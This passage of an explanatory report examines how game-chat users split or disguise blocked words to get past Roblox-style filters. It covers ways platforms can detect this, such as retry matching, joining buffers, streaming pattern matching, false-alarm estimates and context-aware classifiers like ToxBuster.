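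## What masked text tells the platform and the sender

Most of the split messages in the Roblox audit came soon after a masked one, so a platform can use a mask as a cue to check what the user types next. But the sender usually sees the mask too, and can use it to work out what to change.

### Signs that a user is trying again

Four signs recur in the exchanges that Kaushik and Hasan describe. Each also has an innocent explanation.

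| Sign | With "banana" | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Short lines from the same author after a masked message | ######, then "ban", "an" and "a" | The player always types in short lines |
| A readable sentence around a masked gap | "I ate a ######" | The filter masked a harmless word |
| Several masked messages from one user | Five masked lines in ten minutes | The filter handles the user's subject badly |
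| A remark about the filter | "why does it tag everything" | The user is annoyed by a mistake |

(Roblox players say "tag" when the filter masks something.)

None of these is strong evidence alone. Typical messages in League of Legends are under three words long, so short lines are common. Masked gaps seem to be common too. In the audit's collection, masked lines averaged 1.7 separate masked pieces, and the pieces averaged about six or seven symbols, roughly the length of a word. That suggests Roblox often left part of the sentence readable, although a fully masked sentence that kept its spaces would also count as several pieces.

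The signs are more convincing together than alone. When the user in the audit tried to name Discord, all four appeared within six messages: a masked gap in a readable question, a second mask, a complaint about the masking, and then short lines that completed a description of the name.

When a user splits a message from the start, there is no masked text to notice, but other players can still report the message. Roblox's *Safety Snapshot* (2026) explains that the company uses player reports to find new slang and users' attempts to get past its filters.

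### The frequency ratio

To choose which users to read, Kaushik and Hasan calculated a frequency ratio for each one:

frequency ratio = masked messages / all messages from that user

They put users with a ratio above 0.90 in a high group, those between 0.50 and 0.90 in a medium group, and those at 0.50 or below in a low group. One user in the low group had 14 masked messages and a ratio of 0.43. Dividing 14 by 0.43 gives about 33 messages in all, so about 19 got through without a mask. (The figures don't fit exactly, since 14 out of 33 is 0.42 and 14 out of 32 is 0.44. Several other ratios in the audit have the same problem, so the researchers may have counted slightly different sets of messages.)

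"Low" is only relative to the other users in the sample, since 0.43 is roughly ten times the collection's average. The researchers used the groups to get a varied sample and didn't test them as levels of risk.

A platform that did use them that way would misjudge users who get round the filter, because successfully splitting a message lowers the ratio. Suppose two new players each send "I want a banana" and the filter masks it. One gives up, with one masked message out of one and a ratio of 1.00. The other gets round the filter by sending "I want", "a ban" and "ana", which all pass, and lands in the low group with one masked message out of four, a ratio of 0.25.

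At the other extreme, a user with a ratio of 1.00 has had every message at least partly masked. They can't have completed a split message with clean fragments, though the readable parts of several half-masked lines might still combine into a message. The ratio is therefore better at finding users who are repeatedly masked than users who get past the filter. It also means little for someone who has sent only a few messages, which is one reason to set a minimum count, such as the audit's seven masked messages.

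### Comparing the next lines with the blocked message

Kaushik and Hasan had to infer what text each mask replaced. The platform received the original text, so it can check whether the user's next lines rebuild it.

Suppose a player types "I ate a banana" and everyone else sees "I ate a ######". The player then sends "lol", "ban", "an" and "a", while someone else writes "what?" in between. The check could work like this:

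1. Save the original message, the part that the filter masked ("banana"), the author and the time.
2. Collect the same author's next few lines and leave out everyone else's. This gives "lol", "ban", "an" and "a".
3. Normalise the saved word and the new lines in the same way, so that "B4N" would also become "ban".
4. Start from each new line in turn, add the lines after it one by one, and compare the result with the beginning of "banana". Starting from "lol" fails at the first letter. Starting from "ban" gives "ban", "banan" and "banana", which match three, five and then all six letters.
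5. Record a probable retry when the joined lines rebuild the whole word, or enough of it for people to read.
6. Check the original message again with a slower, better model before penalising anyone.

Once "ban" and "an" have matched five letters out of six, the platform could hold the player's next line for a moment and check it before delivery. The first two pieces would still be on the screen, so this only partly solves the problem of late detection.

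This check should produce fewer chance matches than a general search for split words, because it compares the new lines with one recent message instead of a whole word list. If the player reacts to the mask with "ban me then", the match fails at the fourth letter. Short words need more caution, because if the blocked word were "an", ordinary chat would often rebuild it by accident.

The blocked text doesn't have to be on a list, either. It could be a phone number, or a sentence that a classifier blocked because of its meaning. To match a reworded sentence, the platform can compare the words and ignore their order. "My favourite is banana" and "banana is my favourite" contain the same four words, though a letter-by-letter comparison wouldn't match them. A description such as "the yellow fruit" shares no words with the original, so the platform would need a language model to compare the meanings.

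All this requires the platform to store blocked messages, some of which will contain a child's address or phone number. A retry usually follows quickly, so keeping them for a few minutes may be enough. Roblox told Ofcom, the British communications regulator, that it doesn't encrypt communication, so it can read its users' chat. Whether it makes this comparison isn't public.

### Guessing the word behind a mask

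Other players don't have the original, but they can often guess the missing word from the rest of the sentence. Language models can do the same. BERT, a model from 2019, learned partly by predicting hidden words from the words on both sides. *DP-MLM* (2024) gives the formal version. If the hidden word is at position l in a sentence of n words, the model estimates

Pr[w_l = v | w_1 … w_(l−1), w_(l+1) … w_n]

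This is the probability that the hidden word is v, given all the other words. In "I ate a ###### for breakfast", a good model should rank "banana" and "muffin" far above "hammer". It should also rank "orange" low, since that would need "an". If the mask has one symbol per letter, a reader can also rule out "pear".

Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation*, applied this method to moderation. They wanted to find euphemisms, such as slang names for drugs, which are ordinary words that people use in place of forbidden ones. They collected about 1.27 million Reddit posts and trained BERT further on them to learn how people there wrote. Then they hid the known drug names in the posts and had BERT suggest words for the gaps. Words that fitted many gaps were likely to be slang for drugs.

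Some sentences were useless for finding drug slang because the missing word could be nearly anything, as in "Why is it so hard to find". The word missing between "former" and "addict", by contrast, almost has to be a drug. The researchers kept a sentence only if BERT's five best guesses included a known drug name. With this step, five of the method's top ten suggestions were correct, compared with three without it.

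Zhu and colleagues also trained a separate classifier to identify which of 33 drug names had been removed from a sentence. It was right 24% of the time, compared with 3.3% for random guessing. In early tests on hate speech, the method for finding euphemisms produced many false matches for racial slurs, perhaps because people used the slurs interchangeably with general swearwords. The researchers also didn't know whether anyone in their data was trying to evade a filter.

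Models have improved a lot since then. *Recovering from Privacy-Preserving Masking with Large Language Models* (2023) tested larger models at restoring masked text, and current ones are probably better. But a short chat line often has too little context for any model to recover the masked word. "You're a ######" is almost certainly an insult, yet dozens of words would fit. Knowing that it was an insult may be enough to hurt the recipient.

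A platform that has the original message can use a model's guesses at the masked word to test how well the mask hides it. *Towards Quantifying The Privacy Of Redacted Text* (2024) proposes something similar for documents. It has a model generate many full texts that fit the redacted one, then considers their number, variety and quality. In chat, the platform could simply check whether the blocked word is among the model's five best guesses. If it is, other players can probably guess it too, and the platform should mask more of the sentence.

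The model's guess can also be plausible but wrong, as in one of that work's examples. Human readers make the same mistake. If a filter masks a harmless word in "you're such a ######", other players may assume the sender wrote something much worse.

### When the filter is at fault

On 4 August 2021, Roblox's filter began masking ordinary sentences. According to *Chat Filter Filtering Most Non-Caps Sentences* (2021), a thread on the company's developer forum, it blocked "I like string cheese" and most other sentences of more than a few words. When one developer tested it, "The filter." passed, but a full sentence complaining that the filter had become aggressive turned into hash marks. Messages of two or three words mostly got through, as did many sentences typed in capitals. The fault disappeared later that afternoon, came back briefly, and was then fixed.

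While it lasted, innocent players would have looked like they were evading the filter. They had many masked messages, retyped them in capitals and complained about the filter. Anyone who noticed that short messages passed also had a good reason to send a sentence in pieces. The comparison with the blocked original would also have failed. If a player typed "string" and "cheese" after the filter had masked the whole sentence, the check would have correctly found a retry, but of a harmless sentence.

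That is why the procedure above ends by checking the original again. If the better model does not flag it, the platform should deliver the message and record a filter error instead of a user offence. Retries can also help a platform find filter errors, since people have good reason to repeat a harmless sentence that the filter blocked. A sudden rise in masking across thousands of users also suggests an error, because a faulty update is a much more likely cause than a sudden increase in swearing.

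A fault this large is easy to spot, but smaller errors are harder to notice. For example, a filter might regularly misclassify one dialect or one game's vocabulary. The affected players would have high frequency ratios for months, and a platform that looked only at the ratio would count them among its worst users.

### Has anyone measured these signs?

Nobody appears to have published a test of how well any of these signs predicts evasion. The audit can't provide one because Kaushik and Hasan looked only at users whose messages the filter had often masked, and had no comparison group.

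A platform could measure this with data it already has. It would draw a random sample of masked messages, with no more than one per user so that a few persistent people don't dominate. Reviewers would read each original message and the ones that followed it, then judge separately whether the user tried to send the same content again and whether the original broke a rule. They shouldn't know which signs the software found, because that could influence their answers.

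Suppose reviewers read 1,000 masked messages and find a real retry after 100 of them. Short lines followed 300 of the messages, including 70 of the 100 with retries. Using short lines to detect retries would then have a recall of 70% and a precision of 23% (70 out of 300). That precision is better than the 10% the platform would get by picking masked messages at random. It is far too low to justify punishing anyone, but it might justify a second check.

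The platform also needs a sample of messages that it didn't mask. If short lines follow unmasked messages as often as masked ones, they mostly reflect how people type. This sample would also include some users who split a message before the filter had masked anything, and who would otherwise be missing from the recall figure.

### What the sender learns from each attempt

In its 2026 reply to Ofcom, Roblox blacked out some details of its moderation because people could use them to get round its controls. That seems sensible, but anyone can learn something about the filter by typing a message and seeing what happens to it.

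Sending a message and seeing whether the filter blocks it is what computer scientists call a membership query. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) defines this as a query in which a learner submits an example and finds out whether it belongs to a certain set. In chat, the example is a message and the set is everything the filter blocks.

How much a sender learns from one message depends on what the platform shows. Suppose an eight-word message contains one blocked word. If the filter masks only that word, the sender knows which one it was. If it masks the whole message, the sender has to search for the word, but can find it in three more tries by resending half of the words, then half of what remains, and so on (2 × 2 × 2 = 8). Masking the whole message slows the sender down without stopping them. It also gives the platform more chances to notice the search,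 since each new try repeats part of a message it has just blocked. The halving method can fail if a classifier blocked the message for its combination of words, because each half may then pass.

A sender doesn't have to understand the whole filter to get past it. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) credits Lowd and Meek with setting out, in 2005, the problem of how hard it is for a sender to find a version that passes and is close to the original message. "Close" means that the changes are at most (1 + ε) times as bad for the sender as the least bad changes that would pass, where ε is a small number. Changing one letter of "banana" would matter little to the sender, while replacing it with a riddle would be worse because some readers wouldn't understand it.

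*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* proves that for some classifiers a sender can find such a version without locating the boundary between allowed and blocked messages. The proof covers classifiers that divide all possible inputs into two regions, one of which is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in it stays inside it. According to *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017), the number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features the classifier uses, so even a complicated classifier of this kind isn't safe. Chat filters don't fit these assumptions well, since nobody can move smoothly from one word to another, and the proof can't be used to estimate how many tries a Roblox player would need. But the player still needs to find only one version that works, not the whole boundary.

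Adding randomness to the filter's decisions would make them harder to learn. According to the survey, Vorobeychik and Li found that the effect depends on how the defender randomises. In chat this seems a bad idea, because the filter would sometimes have to let through a message it had classified as harmful or block one it had classified as fine, and a sender could try the same message again.

*Adversarial Learning* (2017) makes a more hopeful argument about attackers who copy a commercial classifier by sending it perhaps ten thousand or more queries. It argues that random queries should stand out as unusual, even if the attacker spreads them over many automated accounts that send only ten each. That would help against someone who floods a filter with nonsense, but the users in the audit tried a few versions of something they wanted to say, and each attempt could pass for ordinary chat. Comparing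 the attempts with each other and with the blocked original is more likely to reveal them.

What a sender has learned also goes out of date. Roblox reported in March 2026 that its improved filters had cut the number of attempts to share or ask for personal information that they missed, relative to all chat, by a factor of 20. Some tricks users had found by then would have stopped working, and those users would have had to start testing again.

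### Choosing what to show

A platform can limit what senders learn by showing them less, but innocent users then learn less too.

| Response | What the sender learns | What others see | Cost to an innocent sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask one word | Which word failed | The rest of the sentence | Most of the message arrives, but readers may imagine a worse word |
| Mask the whole message | That something failed | A row of symbols | The message is lost, with no hint of what to change |
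| Block silently | Nothing at first | Nothing | The sender may think everyone is ignoring them |
| Warn and name the rule | Which rule, but not which word | Nothing, unless the platform also masks the text | An undeserved telling-off, but also a reason to appeal or reword |
| Rewrite | Which words failed, if the sender can compare both versions | A clean sentence | Others may read something the sender never meant |

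Silent blocking reveals the least if the sender's screen shows the message as delivered. It stops working once the sender checks from a second account or asks a friend. It also does the most harm when the filter blocks a message by mistake. A player whose call for help disappears has no reason to rephrase it, and the platform never sees the retries and complaints that might have exposed the error.

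A less drastic option is to hide the message from everyone else but tell the sender. The British Heart Foundation's *AI moderation in messaging* describes a service that does this when a message breaks the rules. Other members get no half-masked sentence to complete, and the sender at least knows that the message didn't arrive.

Whether to mask one word or hide the whole message depends on the content. If someone asks a child for a phone number and the filter masks only one word, the child can still tell what the person wants. Hiding the whole message and naming the rule would be safer, even though some of the filter's mistakes would be more annoying. When teammates swear, hiding the whole message could also hide a useful warning about the game, and a reader who guesses a masked swearword comes to little harm.

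### Roblox's warnings and rewritten messages

Roblox warns users that they have broken a rule and asks them to reconsider their language next time. In the company's 2025 experiments with warnings and time-outs, filtered messages fell by 5% and penalties resulting from abuse reports fell by 6%.

The 5% figure is hard to interpret. Some users may have started following the rules, but others may have learned to write messages that the filter missed, which would also reduce the number it caught. Time-outs lower the count too, because users can't send anything while they last. The fall in penalties from abuse reports is reassuring, since more successful evasion would probably have led other players to report more. But time-outs would also reduce those penalties, and Roblox hasn't published results for warnings alone. It could find out whether warnings affect evasion by comparing how often users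 rebuilt a blocked message with and without them.

Even if the whole 5% came from better behaviour, 95 of every 100 filtered messages would remain. Warnings may still be worthwhile, because they take little effort to add and explain the rule to people who didn't know it, but they can't replace a filter that catches retries.

Since February 2026, a mistaken mask can also have more serious consequences. Repeated minor chat offences used to bring a time-out of up to 30 minutes. According to Roblox, time-outs now range from five minutes to several days, depending on how many offences there are and how serious they are. If every retry counts as a new offence, a player who types a harmless sentence five times could look like a repeat offender. It would be fairer to count the attempts as one incident until the original message has gone through a better check.

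In March 2026, Roblox introduced automatic rewriting that removes offending words or replaces them with milder ones, according to GamesBeat's *Roblox rolls out real-time rephrasing feature for profanity*. Everyone in the chat gets a notice that the text has changed, and the sender can see what wasn't allowed. The original message still counts as an offence.

Rewriting hides more from readers than a partial mask does, because "Hurry up!" has no gap where the swearword was. The sender, however, learns about as much as they would from a mask over a single word. Rewriting may still reduce retries, because a player who only wanted teammates to hurry has now told them so. But someone who wanted to insult a teammate has just as much reason to try again. Roblox hasn't published figures on how rewriting affects retries.

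Techdirt's *Roblox Rolls Out AI-Powered Real-Time Rephrasing Of Profanity Within Chat* predicted that the feature would be controversial. Roblox admits that it won't always rephrase messages perfectly, and a bad rewrite attributes words to a player who never typed them. The feature covered only profanity at launch, but Roblox eventually wants to retire hash marks entirely. If it does, anyone who repeats the audit will need another way to find filtered messages, such as recording the notices that accompany rewritten ones.

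## Joining fragments before matching words and numbers

A filter that misses "banana" when it is split into "ban", "an" and "a" can find it by joining the pieces and searching again. The simplest way to do this is to keep each player's last few messages in a temporary store, called a buffer, and check them as one text whenever a new message arrives.

### The joining buffer

For each new message, the platform would do the following:

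1. Find the buffer for this author in this chat room, or start an empty one.
2. Add the new message and the time it arrived.
3. Delete anything too old, such as messages sent more than a minute ago.
4. Normalise the text.
5. Join the messages twice, once with a space at each break and once with no spaces at all.
6. Search both versions for blocked words, phrases and number patterns. Keep only matches that combine part of the new message with part of an earlier one, because the ordinary filter already checks each message separately.
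7. If a match remains, block the new message and clear the buffer. Otherwise, deliver the message.

Suppose a player sends "banana" over four turns:

| Turn | New message | Joined with spaces | Joined without spaces | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | b | b | Deliver |
| 2 | an | b an | ban | Deliver |
| 3 | an | b an an | banan | Deliver |
| 4 | a | b an an a | banana | Match |

The filter finds no match here in the version with spaces. That version is more useful for blocked phrases, such as "fruit salad" sent as two messages, because it still shows where each word begins and ends.

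The same procedure works for numbers. If a user sends the made-up phone number 202-555-0143 one digit per message, the joined text contains the whole number only after the tenth message. A buffer limited to eight messages would never contain it. Normalisation should also turn "four" into 4, since the Roblox user who sent "a code" switched from digits to words. But the 4 in "b4n4n4" stands for an "a", so the platform needs two normalised copies of the text, one for words and one for numbers.

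Joining messages makes the system harder to run, even when the search itself is fast, because the platform has to send all of a player's messages to the same server or keep the buffers where all its servers can reach them.

### Saving a position instead of the text

A platform that prefers not to store chat, even for a minute, can use a search method that Alfred Aho and Margaret Corasick published in 1975 in *Efficient string matching*. The method finds every word on a list in a single pass through a text. It first turns the list into an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them. Each state stands for the beginning of a listed word. For "banana", the states after the starting point are "b", "ba", "ban", "bana", "banan" and "banana", and each matching letter moves the search one state forward.

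When a letter doesn't fit, the search may not have to start again. Suppose the list also contains "nacho" and the text is "banacho". After "bana", the search needs an "n" to continue "banana" but reads a "c". Because "bana" ends in "na", which is how "nacho" begins, the search jumps to the state "na" and moves on to "nac". It then finds "nacho" without rereading any letters. The number of moves doesn't depend on how many words are on the list.

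A message-level filter starts matching from scratch with each message. To find split words, it can save its state at the end of one message and continue from there in the next. If the filter is looking for "banana" and a user sends "ban", it saves the state "ban". The message "an" then takes it to "banan", and "a" completes the word.

Hyperscan, a pattern-matching library, already works this way. Intel's *Scanning for Patterns* explains that its streaming mode saves the state between blocks of text to find patterns that span blocks. This takes a fixed amount of memory for each stream and sometimes slows the search slightly.

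The saved state has drawbacks, though. Hyperscan can't go back to earlier blocks, and Intel's *Compiling Patterns* tells developers to store the text themselves if they need to inspect it. Without the text, a moderator can't see whether a match came from an innocent conversation. The state also doesn't record when each letter arrived, so the platform can't delete only the oldest ones. Instead, the platform could reset the state whenever a player has been silent for, say, 30 seconds. The state still reveals a little of the chat, since "banan" shows that the player's recent text ended in those letters.

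A compromise is to keep only the last few letters of the joined text. If the longest listed word has 20 letters, the last 19 are enough to find any word that the next message completes. The table compares the three methods, assuming messages of 40 characters and one byte per character:

| | Buffer of 12 messages | Last 19 letters | Saved state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory per player and room | About 480 bytes | 19 bytes | About 4 bytes for a simple automaton |
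| Text to search when "a" arrives | Up to 12 messages | 20 letters | 1 letter |
| Misspellings | Can try several corrections | Needs a few spare letters | Needs a larger automaton |
| Text available for a second check | Whole messages | A few letters | None |

Full buffers for a million active players would take about 480 megabytes, which fits in the memory of one ordinary server, so saving memory is a weak reason to choose the automaton. For most studios, the full buffer seems the better choice because they can check its results.

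All three methods can allow for misspellings through approximate matching, which accepts up to a set number of edits (inserted, deleted or replaced letters). Allowing one edit lets a search for "banana" match "bananna", but also "bandana". In Hyperscan, approximate matching uses more memory, runs more slowly and doesn't support UTF-8, the usual encoding for text in most languages. Kaushik and Hasan recommend combining approximate matching with regularly updated lists of slang. They suggest, without having tested it, that this might catch altered spellings better than a language model and at lower cost.

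### Split attacks on computer networks

Network engineers faced a similar problem long before game studios did. An intrusion prevention system searches network traffic for signatures, strings of data known to belong to attacks. Data travels in packets, so an attacker can split a signature across two packets so that neither contains all of it. The standard defence is to reassemble the packets into a continuous stream before searching. Suricata's *Inspection of raw stream data* describes a current system that does this and also normalises the data and handles gaps in it.

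Reassembly requires memory for every connection. Varghese, Fingerhut and Bonomi (2006), in *Detecting Evasion Attacks at High Speeds without Reassembly*, proposed a method called Split-Detect that needs less memory. It cuts each signature into pieces and looks for any whole piece within a single packet. "ATTACK SIGNATURE", for example, becomes four pieces of four characters, counting the space. To avoid sending a whole piece in one packet, an attacker has to split every piece across packets, which means sending several packets of no more than six characters. If the system finds a whole piece, or enough small packets close together or out of order, it passes the connection to a slower system that does full reassembly.

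The researchers simulated this on recorded traffic. With 40-byte signatures cut into four to eight pieces, the fast system had to track only 4% to 7% of connections, and it passed 5% to 11% of the traffic to the slow one. The simulation didn't include actual signatures, so these figures leave out harmless packets that happen to contain a piece.

Split-Detect would work less well for short words in chat. Varghese and colleagues use pieces of at least four bytes, but warn that a piece like "HELO", a greeting between mail programs, would send every connection containing it to the slow system. "Banana" fits only one four-letter piece. Three-letter pieces would be "ban" and "ana", and players often say "ban". Short messages are also normal in games. The method might suit longer strings, such as invitation links to other apps.

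A studio could still borrow the idea of starting a buffer only after something unusual happens, such as a player sending a message of four letters or fewer. That would save memory, but it would miss a word split across longer messages, such as "I like ban" followed by "ana bread".

Blocking the last piece also works better on a network than in chat. If an attack needs the whole signature, the system can stop it by dropping the packet that completes it. In chat, people can often recognize a word before the last piece arrives, as with "banan" for "banana".

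### Which messages to join

Limiting the buffer to a number of messages is easy, but it can join lines that a quiet player wrote an hour apart. A time limit avoids this, though a fast typist could fill the buffer with a lot of text. It makes sense to use both, such as 12 messages and 60 seconds. A sender could wait a minute between pieces, but in a busy room the earlier ones would scroll off the screen. The time limit should depend on how long a line stays on screen.

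The studio also has to decide whose messages to join. In Kaushik and Hasan's examples of split messages, one user sends all the pieces. But two friends, or one person with two accounts, could send "ban" from one account and "ana" from the other. Joining everyone's messages in order would catch that, but would miss the same two pieces from one player if someone else wrote "what?" in between. It would also combine messages from unrelated people. Joining by author is the better default, perhaps with a second buffer for the whole room, checked only for phone numbers.

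Filler is harder to deal with. If a player sends "ban", "lol", "an" and "a", readers can ignore the "lol", but the joined text is "banlolana". Network attackers similarly insert packets that reach the filter but not the target. In an example from Varghese and colleagues, the filter receives "ATT", "JNK" and "ACK" and can't determine whether the target will read "ATTJNK" or "ATTACK".

A chat filter could leave out common reactions such as "lol" and "ok", or try combinations that skip lines. A buffer of ten messages has ten unbroken runs that end with the newest message. Allowing one skipped line within a run raises this to 46 combinations, and allowing any number of skips raises it to 512. A computer can check 512 short strings quickly, but each one could contain a word that nobody meant to write.

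### Services that join messages

Some companies offer message joining as a service. Moderation API's *Context awareness for message moderation* describes one such service. Developers send a conversation ID, an author ID or preferably both with each message. If they turn the feature on, the service retrieves the latest messages from the same conversation and analyses them together with the new one.

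In one of Moderation API's examples, a user sends an eight-digit phone number one digit at a time, and the service flags the last digit. In another, it flags the final letter of a swear word sent over four messages. In both cases, the earlier pieces have already gone through. The examples show what the feature is for, but they aren't test results, and Moderation API gives no detection or false-alarm rates with them.

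Other services leave joining fragments to the developer. Stream's *AI Text (NLP)* describes an engine that classifies "each text on its own", although it also detects spam from timing and repetition across messages. Stream's *Platform Circumvention Prevention* suggests looking for personal information with a pre-send webhook, which runs the developer's own code before a chat message goes out. The webhook would be a good place for a joining buffer.

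### Words that nobody typed

Joining messages can produce blocked words by accident. If a game blocks "peach", a player who sends "hurry up" and then "each take a door" will trigger the filter. "It's urban" followed by "an apartment" contains "banana" once the spaces are removed.

A rough formula gives the number of accidents to expect. Suppose players send L messages an hour, each following an earlier one from the same author, and the list has W words of n letters. A word can lie across the break between two messages in n − 1 ways. If each letter matches by chance with probability p, then:

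false alarms per hour = L × W × (n − 1) × p^n

Two letters picked at random from English text are the same about 6.5% of the time, so p is roughly 0.065. For L, the Roblox audit provides a starting point, with about 2 million lines in 336 hours, or 6,000 an hour. (The real rate may be lower. Kaushik and Hasan also say they recorded each of eight combinations of game and age setting for seven days, which would come to 1,344 hours and about 1,500 lines an hour.) With 100 blocked words of each length, the formula gives:

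| Length of blocked word | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|
| 3 letters | 330 |
| 4 letters | 32 |
| 5 letters | 3 |
| 6 letters | 0.2 |

Real chat isn't made of random letters, so the true figures for a particular list could be quite different. But short words will usually cause most of the false alarms. Leaving three-letter words out of the joined search would cut the total from about 365 an hour to 35.

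The filter can also require a match to begin at the start of a typed word and end at the end of one. "Ban", "an" and "a" would still match, but "urban" and "an apartment" would not, because the match begins in the middle of "urban". If one letter in four begins a word and one in four ends one, about 1 in 16 accidental matches would remain, or roughly two an hour. A sender could evade this rule by adding extra letters, as in "xban" and "anax", but that makes the word harder to read.

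The time between messages may also help. Someone spelling out a word probably sends the pieces within a few seconds of each other, so the filter could leave messages separate when the pause between them is longer. The studio would have to measure its own players' timing to choose the limit.

Limiting the search to authors with a recent mask would narrow it further. About 4.6% of the lines in the audit contained a mask, so if masks were spread evenly, about 13% of messages would have one among the author's previous three lines. Searching only those messages would reduce two false alarms an hour to about 0.3, but it would miss anyone who split a message from the start. I would keep the joined search on for everyone and add the shorter words to it only after a mask.

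At the per-message rate that produced two false alarms an hour, Roblox's 6.1 billion messages a day would produce more than 2 million false alarms daily. Each match would need a second check.

Joining numbers can also create false matches. If a player counts down from ten to zero, one number per line, the joined text is "109876543210", which contains the ten-digit string "9876543210". The filter can make an exception for digits that count steadily up or down. Scores and prices are less predictable, so they are harder to exclude.

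### When readers have seen the earlier pieces

Blocking the last letter of "banana" or the last digit of a phone number achieves little, because the recipient can guess what is missing. Someone who has nine of a phone number's ten digits has only ten possible numbers to try.

The platform could also withdraw the earlier pieces, if its chat window can change delivered messages. This helps when the recipient hasn't looked at the screen yet or wants to copy the number later, but not once someone has written it down. If the match was an accident, players will see several harmless lines disappear for no apparent reason.

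A third option is to hold a message back when it brings the joined text close to a match. If the filter holds a ten-digit phone number from the seventh digit on, readers see only six digits, which leaves 10,000 possible numbers to try. For "banana", the filter could hold the "an" that turns "ban" into "banan". During the delay, a slower model can check the joined text and decide whether to release the message. Some innocent messages would arrive late, so the delay is easier to justify for a phone number sent to a child than for a swear word among adults.

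Human review is usually too slow to solve the problem. Stream's *Mask Sensitive Content* warns that a flagged message stays visible until a moderator reviews it, and describes an action that immediately masks the blocked words and flags the message. When a word is split across messages, no single message contains a blocked word, so this action would also need a buffer that joins messages.

### Pieces with altered spelling

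A joined search finds "banana" only if the normalised pieces spell "banana" or something close to it. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome*, measured how often people write toxic words in other ways. They studied posts about games on Reddit and the Chinese platform Weibo, focusing on otome games, which are romance games aimed mainly at women. From the toxic posts in the otome communities, they collected 4,013 different toxic expressions in Chinese and 606 in English. Nearly 40% of those on Weibo used some kind of variation:

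| Variation | Weibo | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Slang and memes | 26.49% | 16.17% |
| Abbreviations | 6.58% | 5.11% |
| Substituted characters | 5.03% | 0.33% |
| Emoji | 1.79% | 1.16% |
| Total | 39.89% | 22.77% |

Normalisation mainly helps with substituted characters, which make up only about one-eighth of the variations on Weibo. The filter can catch slang and abbreviations only if someone adds them to the list and keeps it up to date.

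The Reddit figure for substituted characters is probably too low. The researchers kept only runs of two or more letters from English posts, which would remove "b4n4n4" completely. They also counted each expression once, however often people used it, so the percentages don't show how common these variations are in everyday posts. Zhang and colleagues treat all their figures as lower bounds, since their detector may have missed the best-disguised posts. People may also use some of the slang to show they belong to a group, not to get past a filter.

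A language model can restore disguised text that a fixed table of substitutions can't. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *ReCAST*, worked on Chinese phone text messages about fraud, gambling and pornography. The senders used characters that sound or look alike, put spaces and symbols inside words, and broke up web addresses. The researchers compared several ways of classifying 1,000 real messages, about a quarter of them harmless:

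| Method | Correct category | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the message as sent | 75.8% | 0.67 seconds |
| Restore the text, then classify it | 83.4% | 1.42 seconds |
| ReCAST | 86.6% | 0.71 seconds |

ReCAST first learns from examples that mark the disguised parts, name each trick and give the restored text. It then trains mainly to give only the category. In use, it doesn't have to write out the restored message, so it takes half as long as the two-step method.

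Another version, trained on 20,000 extra disguised examples labeled only by category, reached 80.6%. These results suggest that teaching a model how people disguise words works better than just showing it more disguised messages. But ReCAST, at 0.71 seconds, is far slower than a word list, and it wrongly flagged 7 of 250 harmless messages (2.8%). At that rate, a chat with 6,000 harmless messages an hour would have 168 false alarms an hour.

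Huang and colleagues classified each text message separately, so their results don't show how well ReCAST would handle joined chat messages. A studio trying it could start with joined text that nearly matches a blocked word, where a simple search is least likely to be enough.

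## Judging a message by the conversation around it

Joining "ban", "an" and "a" recovers the blocked word, but joining doesn't help with "what school do you go to?", which is already readable. A classmate or an adult stranger might ask that question, and only the earlier messages can show which. A conversation-level classifier is a model that classifies a message, or a whole stretch of chat, using several messages together. It might also detect a split word, since it receives all the pieces, but researchers have hardly tested that.

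### What ToxBuster reads

Suppose a player in a match has written "ban" and "an" to everyone, an opponent has answered "lol", and the player now sends "a". Ubisoft's ToxBuster model takes as input the earlier lines in order, a separator marker, and then the new line. Yang and colleagues borrowed this layout from question-answering models, putting the history where the question would go and the new line where the answer would go. The model then labels each word of the new line as non-toxic or as one of eight kinds of toxic text.

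BERT, the language model inside ToxBuster, can process at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. If a match has more chat than that, the earliest lines are cut first. In the researchers' data from Rainbow Six Siege, an online shooter, a match averaged 69 lines of about three words each, so the whole history would usually fit.

The text alone doesn't show who wrote what, so ToxBuster attaches three codes to every token:

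- **Player:** The author of the new line is always 0. Teammates get the next numbers, starting with whoever wrote most recently, and in a five-a-side match the opponents start at 5.
- **Team:** The author's team is 0 and the other team is 1.
- **Channel:** The line went either to the author's team or to everyone.

BERT represents each token as a list of numbers and adds a second list for the token's position. ToxBuster adds one more list for each code:

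input = token + position + player + team + channel

In the example, "ban", "an" and "a" all have player code 0, and "lol" has 5. These codes let a model follow one person's lines through a busy chat. The numbering restarts with every new line, so 0 means "the person typing now" in any match.

The model could still fail to recognise "banana" in the three pieces. BERT treats a common word like "banana" as a single unit rather than six letters, and "ban", "an" and "a" are three other units. Nothing in the input shows that the three together spell "banana". The model would have to learn this from labelled examples of split words, which are rare in ordinary training data.

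### Which earlier lines helped

Yang and colleagues trained ToxBuster with different amounts of history on 95,612 labelled lines from Rainbow Six Siege and compared the results:

| What the model could read besides the new line | F1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.36% |
| The player's own earlier lines | 78.89% |
| Those and teammates' lines | 81.30% (probably a misprint) |
| Those and opponents' public lines | 81.70% |
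| Everything, including opponents' private team chat | 81.68% |
| The player's team chat and all public lines, with the three codes | 83.25% |

(The third figure can't be right, because F1 is never higher than the average of precision and recall, which were 80.51% and 80.10%. The recall and F1 may have changed places.)

The player's own lines are the history that matters most for a split message, but they added only 1.5 points. Results without history typically varied by almost as much, 1.3 points, between training runs. The other visible lines added another 2.8 points.

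A player's own lines may still help against splitting, because the test wasn't about evasion. The researchers labelled ordinary chat and didn't add split messages to it. If one line in 1,000 completed a split word, a model that caught every one of them would score only about a tenth of a point higher than a model that caught none.

Of the three codes, the player code helped most, raising F1 from 81.70% to 82.43% by itself, while the team code added almost nothing. The model evidently benefits from information about which lines have the same author. F1 reached 83.25% with the separate codes, but only 82.12% when the researchers typed the same details in front of each line as ordinary text.

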